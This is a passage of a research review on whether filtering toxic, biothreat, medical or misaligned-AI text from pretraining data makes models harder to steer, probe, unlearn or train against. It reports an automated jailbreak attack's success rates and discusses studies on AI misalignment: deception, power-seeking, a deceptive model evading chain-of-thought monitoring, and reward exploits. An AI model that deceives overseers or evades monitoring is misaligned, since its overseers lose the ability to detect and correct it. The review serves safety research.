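After fine-tuning, the forum text lowered toxicity by only about two points. After DPO, it lowered the Real Toxicity Prompts score by more than half and raised loss by 0.02. The DPO result is stronger evidence for the practical claim than the steering results, because the reduction is large on both sets of prompts and the increase in loss is small.

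With DPO, the gain was larger on Real Toxicity Prompts than on Toxigen, the reverse of the pattern with steering. The added posts evidently improved control over the wider range of toxic text in Real Toxicity Prompts, so the weak steering result there is probably related to the steering directions.

But prompting and DPO don't steer a model along a single direction chosen by the experimenter, so their success is weak evidence about whether concepts' directions overlap. A model trained on a lot of abusive text may be better at recognizing which texts an instruction or a preference pair is meant to discourage. That would fit the claim that filtering weakens control, but leave open whether overlapping directions are the reason.

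### Attacks on the steered models

Li and colleagues also ran an automated attack, which searches for prompts that make a model give harmful answers. It succeeded on 80 per cent of 200 harmful requests with the clean model and 82 per cent with the 10 per cent model. Strong steering lowered these rates to 46 and 38.5 per cent.

Steering clearly helped both models, but the difference of 7.5 percentage points between them is less certain. If the two sets of results are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 5 points and a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly −2 to 17. If both models faced the same 200 requests, comparing their results on each request could give a more precise estimate, but Li and colleagues did not publish the results needed to do this.

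The two steered models also differ in general ability. Under strong steering, the model trained only on clean data had a loss of 2.88, while the model trained with added toxic data had a loss of 3.23. A model that predicts text less well may fail to give a harmful answer for that reason alone, so the test adds little support for the idea that toxic training data protects a model from attack.

### What else came with the forum text

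Adding the posts also changed the size and style of the training data. The 10 per cent mixture had about two billion more tokens than the clean one. Li and colleagues repeated the MMLU test with equal numbers of tokens but didn't report doing the same for steering. C4 also has comparatively little informal, argumentative text, and a model trained on few arguments may represent tone poorly, whether or not those arguments are abusive.

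A useful control would be to train another set of models with the same amount of harmless text from the same forum. Perspective API could sort the posts, so the mixtures would differ in toxicity but share the forum's style and most of its topics. If the harmless posts made steering almost as effective, the benefit would come from the style of the data. If they had no effect on steering, toxicity would be the likely cause.

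### Why more than 10 per cent was worse

When Li and colleagues steered the models, toxicity on Toxigen fell as the share of forum text rose to 10 per cent, then increased again, though it stayed below the clean model's level. Fine-tuning and DPO gave their best results at 10 or 15 per cent. Li and colleagues treat 10 per cent as the best share for models and datasets of this size and advise developers to find the best share for their own.

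A plausible reason is that the gain in control levels off while the model's toxicity before steering keeps rising. In the toy transformer, the rare features' entanglement stopped falling once it neared that of the other features. Suppose that models trained on data with 5, 10 and 15 per cent toxic text have toxicity scores of 40, 46 and 52 before steering, and that steering leaves 40, 30 and 29 per cent of those scores. The scores after steering are 16, 13.8 and 15.1. Final toxicity rises between the second and third models even though steering removes a slightly larger share of it. Li and colleagues conclude that too much toxic data can reduce steerability, but final toxicity can rise without any loss of steerability.

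The number of heads steered may also matter. With 25 per cent forum text, more heads detected toxicity well, but steering still changed only 30. If the model represents toxicity in 60 heads, for example, steering leaves half of them unchanged. Repeating the test with more heads steered would show whether this happens. The limit on heads can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning and DPO aren't restricted to particular heads and also did worse at 20 per cent.

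A model trained on billions of abusive posts might instead learn finer distinctions. It could represent threats, slurs and conspiracy theories along separate directions, and a single toxicity direction would then cover less of the toxic text the model can write. This would be the reverse of minority collapse, where a network merges classes because they are rare. If this happens, the directions of probes trained separately on each kind of abuse should move apart as the share of toxic text in pretraining grows.

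The exact turning point is uncertain because each mixture had only two training runs, and the results at 10 and 15 per cent after DPO differ by less than a point on both sets of prompts. The rise of two to three points at 20 per cent is somewhat more convincing.

### Larger models, other concepts and longer training

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published replication of this experiment in a larger model or with another concept, though later papers on filtering discuss the result. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* found that base models trained only on safe text were the least safe under ordinary text generation, and describes this finding as complementary. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, report the opposite for medical knowledge, where filtering made it easier to train refusals.

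The closest evidence on other concepts is observational. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted steering vectors for four traits from 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. Vectors for some traits worked after 0.22 per cent of pretraining. The vector for "evil" reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour barely worked by the end. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute the order to how common and how simple each trait is, but they didn't vary the training data, so they can't separate the two causes, and humour may be late because it is difficult.

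Their results also suggest that the toxicity findings may not apply to models trained for much longer. The earliest usable vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining, so the directions kept changing long after steering began to work. Li and colleagues stopped training at 20 to 26 billion tokens, which is early by current standards.

A model trained only on filtered text might catch up with more training. If 0.1 per cent of C4 is toxic, the clean model encountered about 20 million toxic tokens, while the 10 per cent model trained on around two billion tokens of forum text. At that rate, training the clean model on two trillion tokens of similar web text would include about two billion toxic tokens. The gap should then mostly close if control depends on the number of examples, as it seemed to for the facts that Merullo and colleagues studied,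 but remain if control depends on toxicity's share of the data. Comparing checkpoints from longer runs of the same two mixtures would distinguish these possibilities.

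## Whether models trained on less of a concept are harder to control

Li and colleagues made toxicity easier to control by adding abusive text to the training data. If the argument against filtering is right, removing text about a concept should make the concept harder to detect, steer or train against. Several groups have pretrained models after removing or rewriting the text about a subject. Some of these models were harder to control, and others were easier.

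### Removing knowledge of biological threats

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They had a language model compile a blocklist of technical terms from 24,453 scientific papers, which served as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material. About 8 per cent of the documents in the main training corpus contained at least two of these terms. The "strong" filter removed every such document. The "weak" filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but in the final 50 billion it removed a document only if a classifier also judged it unsafe. For that last stage, the researchers replaced the removed documents with others that contained blocked terms but that the classifier had approved, so the model still trained on plenty of technical biology.

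When the filtered models had to complete answers without seeing a list of options, they did no better than chance on questions about the removed material. Their general abilities hardly changed. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on the kind of papers that had been removed, for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. Scores rose but stayed below those of the unfiltered model. They call this resistance to tampering because they expect enough good data to overcome it eventually.

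They also applied circuit breaking, a safeguard that trains a model to scramble its own activations when it processes dangerous text. It can work only if the model represents dangerous text differently from harmless text. Filtering and circuit breaking together withstood attacks better than either method alone, which suggests that filtering hadn't made the two representations too hard to separate. The benefit of combining them was clearest on 1,000 questions that came with a passage containing the answer. Models that were only filtered could read the answer off the passage, but those that also had circuit breaking mostly couldn't. No model withstood fine-tuning followed by this open-book test.

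This result counts against the argument, though not decisively. Circuit breaking trains a model on examples of dangerous text, which might improve a representation that was poor to begin with. A model trained on a lot of ordinary biology may also identify a paper on pathogens by its general subject. O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models' behaviour and left their internal mechanisms to later work.

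In one attack that resembles steering, O'Brien and colleagues searched for vectors that would draw out correct answers when added to the activations at one of five layers. The vectors worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but failed when the models saw no options, so the researchers suspect that the vectors supplied a trick for multiple-choice tests. A steering vector can strengthen a concept the model already has, but it is a poor way to supply missing facts.

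### Removing medicine one token at a time

Rathi and Radford compared document filtering, which must keep or discard a whole document, with filtering individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. A small classifier marked the medical tokens in educational web text, and they then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on that text. One method, loss masking, lets the model read medical tokens but doesn't train it to predict them. The other, removal, also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it.

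Rathi and Radford express the damage as lost compute. For their largest model, token removal worsened the prediction of medical text as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 7,000 would, and document filtering as much as cutting it by a factor of about 30. Training compute here grows roughly with the square of model size, so these figures correspond to unfiltered models of about 20 million and 330 million parameters. Their smallest model had 61 million parameters and used about 1/900 of the largest one's compute. The figure of 7,000 therefore seems to come from extending the trend below the range they measured, and is less certain than the figure of 30.

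The largest models trained on filtered data scored close to random guessing on two medical exams. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly and had no visible effect on subjects further from medicine.

### Recognising and refusing medical questions

Rathi and Radford also tested whether these models were harder to control. They first trained linear probes to tell medical tokens from other tokens. The probes did worse on small models trained with token filtering than on small unfiltered ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew and was marginal in the largest. This agrees with the prediction from toy models that extra width protects rare concepts, although the larger models also trained on more text. The test is fairly easy, because words such as "catheter" reveal the subject.

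The 1.8-billion-parameter models were then trained to refuse consumer health questions and answer ordinary requests. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the model trained on unfiltered data, and hardly ever refused ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests nearly as often as health questions, so it had not learned to tell them apart.

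Rathi and Radford suggest that after token filtering a model can refuse whatever looks unfamiliar. Even without understanding medicine, it can detect that a question contains words it has never learned about. Toxicity is different because most abuse uses familiar words, and the model has to recognise what they mean in context.

If the explanation is right, filtered models should have trouble with distinctions *within* medicine. Rathi and Radford trained probes to tell tokens in neurology papers from tokens in infectious disease papers, and the probes did clearly worse on the filtered models than on the unfiltered one. This resembles minority collapse, although the cause may be different. A developer could train a filtered model to refuse all medical questions, but would struggle to make it refuse questions about pathogens while still answering questions about strokes.

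In the refusal results, the model trained after document filtering was the hardest to control, and the model trained after token removal was the easiest. Document filtering leaves medical sentences scattered through other documents, so the subject becomes rare, while token removal comes closest to making it absent. If rarity explains this order, partial filtering would be the worst option, as the first section suggested. However, a document filter also discards the harmless text around medical passages, which may also have affected the result. Rathi and Radford repeated the refusal training with three random seeds, but this doesn't measure how much the result would vary if they repeated the pretraining. Steering might also give a different order, because it has to use the model's existing representation of medicine, which refusal training can change.

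### Deleting what a filter leaves

A developer who can't remove every relevant document from the training data might delete the remaining knowledge after training, which researchers call unlearning. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) found in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* that knowledge that appears often in the training data is harder to delete than knowledge that appears rarely.

One study trained four small models, with 20 to 210 million parameters, on 10,000 invented biographies, with one group of people appearing ten times as often as the others. It then trained the models to stop answering questions about either the common group or the rare group. In the smallest model, accuracy on questions about employers fell below 20 per cent for both groups. But when the model had to complete biographies instead, its accuracy was still about 20 percentage points higher for the common group.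 Larger models retained more of the biographies even while they answered the questions incorrectly.

Krishnan and colleagues repeated the test on OLMo-7B with real facts, such as capitals and book authors. In each set, the typical common fact appeared at least 100 times as often in the training data as the typical rare one. The model again forgot rare facts faster and more completely than common ones.

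Merullo and colleagues found that edits work best on relations whose terms often appear together, and badly on rare ones such as stars and their constellations. This seems to conflict with the previous result, but redirecting an answer is a different task from erasing a fact. A model may store a common fact along a clean direction, which an edit can use, and also be able to recall it by several routes, all of which unlearning has to disable. A concept that appears often in training could therefore be easier to steer but harder to remove.

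The method of unlearning also matters. Krishnan and colleagues trained some models to answer "I don't know", which changed their answers but did not remove the knowledge. These models could still complete the biographies with at least 98 per cent accuracy, whether the people appeared often or rarely in the training data.

These experiments compare how much of the deleted knowledge survives. A better test of crowding would measure whether deleting rare facts damages unrelated facts more than deleting common ones does. Researchers could make this comparison, since deleting employers from the smallest model cut accuracy on questions about people outside both groups by about 25 per cent.

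A filter that makes knowledge rarer could thus make later unlearning more effective, but the unlearning may not last. Rathi and Radford applied a leading unlearning method to their largest unfiltered model and then fine-tuned it on medical text. The model recovered its medical ability with one-thirteenth as many tokens as the model trained with token removal needed, and two-thirds as many as the model trained with document filtering needed.

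### Rewriting harmful text

Developers can also keep a harmful subject in the training data but change what the data teaches about it. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* describes models with 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on 600 billion tokens. The researchers began with only safe text and later added harmful documents rewritten to explain the dangers, as well as conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. For some models, they also inserted a special tag at random positions in harmful text so that the models learned to predict the tag there.

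| Start of the interventions | Tokens from then on | Average score on seven ability tests | Score on trivia questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of training | 600 billion | 37.2% | 12.7% |
| 20% | 480 billion | 36.7% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 240 billion | 35.6% | 5.8% |
| Never | 0 | 36.1% | 6.0% |

Under ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the most likely to continue a harmful prompt, and the models that started at 20 or 60 per cent were the least likely. Instruction-tuned models showed a similar pattern. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems, which tends to erode safety training, and the model that started at 20 per cent held up best.

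The result is weaker evidence against filtering than it appears, because the safe-only model lacked more than knowledge of harm. The other models had also read many examples of an assistant refusing harmful requests, which may be enough to explain why they complied less. The comparison also doesn't show that raw harmful text would have helped, because the researchers rewrote most of it.

The researchers also tested the models' representations by training linear probes on the last layer to separate safe web documents from unsafe ones. The probes worked better the earlier the interventions had started. This effect was slight without the tags and larger with them.

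Models that started on the new material earlier were also trained on more of it, so the effects of timing and amount are hard to separate. The researchers reply that safety did not rise steadily with amount, since the middle starting points did best. That is a fair answer for behaviour, but probe accuracy improved with every earlier start, so the amount of material could entirely explain that improvement. A model can also predict the tags only if its last layer records whether the text is harmful. Training with tags therefore works much like training a probe inside the model, and it shows little about the effect of frequency alone.

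The model with the best probes was the safest when sampled with a method that writes ten continuations at once and repeatedly drops the half most likely to lead to the tag, but not under ordinary sampling. A clear internal distinction between safe and unsafe text thus helped when a tool used it. Even with this method, however, the models that started at 20 or 60 per cent resisted optimised attack prompts better.

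### Warnings that repeat the harmful text

Adding a warning may do little if the harmful content stays intact. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model on insecure code, presented either as normal code or with labels such as "do not use".

| Fine-tuning data | Share of outputs with insecure code |
|---|---|
| None | 16.7% |
| Insecure code, no warning | 83.3% |
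| Insecure code with warnings | 76.7% |
| Descriptions of the flaws, without code | 33.3% |
| Passing references, such as fiction about hacking | 23.3% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% |

The data are too few to support Enkhbayar's conclusion that a warning gives essentially no protection. All the rates are multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests about 30 outputs in each condition. If so, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of warnings runs from a reduction of 27 percentage points to an increase of 14. The large rise over the original model is convincing, however. Every output of the model trained on warnings contained the warning text, along with any code it produced.

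Enkhbayar also argues that models use the same latent features to describe a behaviour and to perform it. In a sparse autoencoder for a different model, Gemma 2 2B, a latent associated with running code was about equally active for insecure code with and without a warning, and much less active for secure code. But the model was writing the code in both insecure cases, so a latent that responds to the code should be active in both, whether or not the model also represents the warning. A better test would compare insecure code with a prose description of the same flaw.

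Holding four related latents at zero during fine-tuning stopped the model from learning to write insecure code, but setting them to zero after fine-tuning, while the model ran, didn't stop it from writing that code. The experiment covers one narrow skill in a fine-tuned model, so it is weak evidence about pretraining. Still, it suggests that the rewritten documents in *Safety Pretraining* may need to remove the harmful instructions, as well as add an explanation, to work.

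### Text about misaligned AI

The same choices arise for text about misaligned AI systems, which act against their developers' intentions, for example by deceiving people or seeking power. A model trained on a lot of this text might learn to predict that an AI assistant will behave that way, and then do so itself.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this with 6.9-billion-parameter models. They built their baseline from O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model, and trained another model on data from which they had removed most text about AI, about 9 per cent of documents. They trained two more on unfiltered data plus invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, that showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. They then asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. The last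 column below covers questions that they had not used to write the invented documents.

| Base model | Misaligned choices, questions matched to the documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering therefore reduced an unwanted tendency, but adding good examples reduced it much more. Many of the added documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, so the most aligned model was trained on more text about misalignment than the baseline, but that text also showed what to do instead. Random guessing would give 50 per cent, so the unfiltered model's 45 per cent could reflect uncertainty as much as a preference.

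All four models then went through the same fine-tuning and preference training, after which the model with added misaligned examples was *less* misaligned than the unfiltered one. Citing Li and colleagues, Tice and colleagues suggest that it may have been easier to correct because it had learned more about bad behaviour. Other details make this less certain. The model's misalignment had already dropped sharply early in the last stage of pretraining, for reasons they couldn't explain. When they added misaligned examples only near the end of pretraining, the extra misalignment persisted after the later training. Each condition had only one pretraining run.

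### The debate over filtering misalignment text

Besides imitation, researchers who favour filtering worry that a deceptive model could use what it learned in training about how its developers monitor it. Tice and colleagues give the example of detailed discussions of chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. A model trained without such discussions would have to work out the monitoring methods and evade them on the first attempt. But filtering the training data can't keep this information from a model with a search tool, as O'Brien and colleagues showed for biology.

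After later training, and with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the unfiltered model still made the misaligned choice 34 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for the model with added aligned examples. This is evidence against the view of some opponents of filtering, who expect it to have little effect because later training shapes a model's behaviour far more strongly than the stories in its earlier training data. The evidence is limited, because the safety data in that later training dealt mostly with misuse and toxicity, and AI companies train their models for longer and with other methods.

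Another objection to filtering is that training data needs to show a model what developers regard as bad behaviour. Training might accidentally reward a model for exploiting a flaw in how its work is scored. A model already trained on descriptions of such exploits may treat this one as a known mistake with limited meaning, while one that wasn't may generalise from the reward more broadly and in worse ways. Filtering could also make models less useful for research on AI safety or for advising governments about it. Supporters of adding good examples reply that their method avoids both problems because it leaves the original text in place. The method lowered average ability scores by 2 to 4 percentage points.

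Others doubt that the stories are the main danger. An agent with almost any goal can pursue it better with more power, so a capable model might seek power even if it had never read about AI systems doing so. Testing small models on multiple-choice scenarios can't settle this.

The effect on probes is also unknown. Filtering out text about AI leaves plenty of text about people who lie, so a model would probably still learn a general direction for deception. But it might lose the distinction between a person deceiving a rival and an AI deceiving its overseers, just as the filtered medical models lost distinctions within medicine. A developer monitoring for deception by AI would then get false alarms from text about human deception, such as spy novels.

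### Rare, absent or rewritten

Part of the disagreement comes from how much of the concept remains in the training data. After token removal, medicine was nearly absent, and the model could learn to refuse whatever was unfamiliar. Toxicity filters leave plenty of abuse that is phrased in ordinary words, so toxicity becomes rare but not absent. Filters for dangerous knowledge can also remove only part of it. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a test of harmful abilities fell by 33 per cent relative to random guessing, so the models probably kept much of what they would otherwise have known.

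Rewriting text still leaves the concept common in the training data, and the outcome depends on what the rewritten text demonstrates. A model trained on intact insecure code accompanied by warnings still learned to write insecure code. Training on stories in which an AI rejects a harmful action taught a model to reject that action.

The results from filtering documents are harder to reconcile. Circuit breaking worked after O'Brien and colleagues filtered out documents on biological threats, but refusal training generalised badly after Rathi and Radford filtered out medical documents. The difference may come from the subject removed, since biological threats are a narrow topic within biology, which the models otherwise learned well, whereas medicine is a broad field. It may instead come from the safeguard used. Researchers could find out by applying both safeguards to both sets of models.

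The evidence also only partly supports O'Brien and colleagues' proposal that filtering works for knowledge but not for propensities. They found that models from *Safety Pretraining* trained on data filtered for harmful content didn't consistently resist hostile fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. But Tice and colleagues did reduce a propensity by filtering. Their case may be unusual because a model learns how AI systems behave mainly from text about AI, which a filter can find by its vocabulary, whereas toxicity appears in writing on every subject.

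Most of these results concern behaviour or probe accuracy, so it is unclear whether filtering made any direction overlap more with others. Tice and colleagues have released their models for probing and steering experiments. Researchers could extract a deception vector from each of the filtered and unfiltered models, measure its overlap with a fixed set of other concepts, and compare how much general ability each model loses when steering reduces deceptive answers by the same amount.
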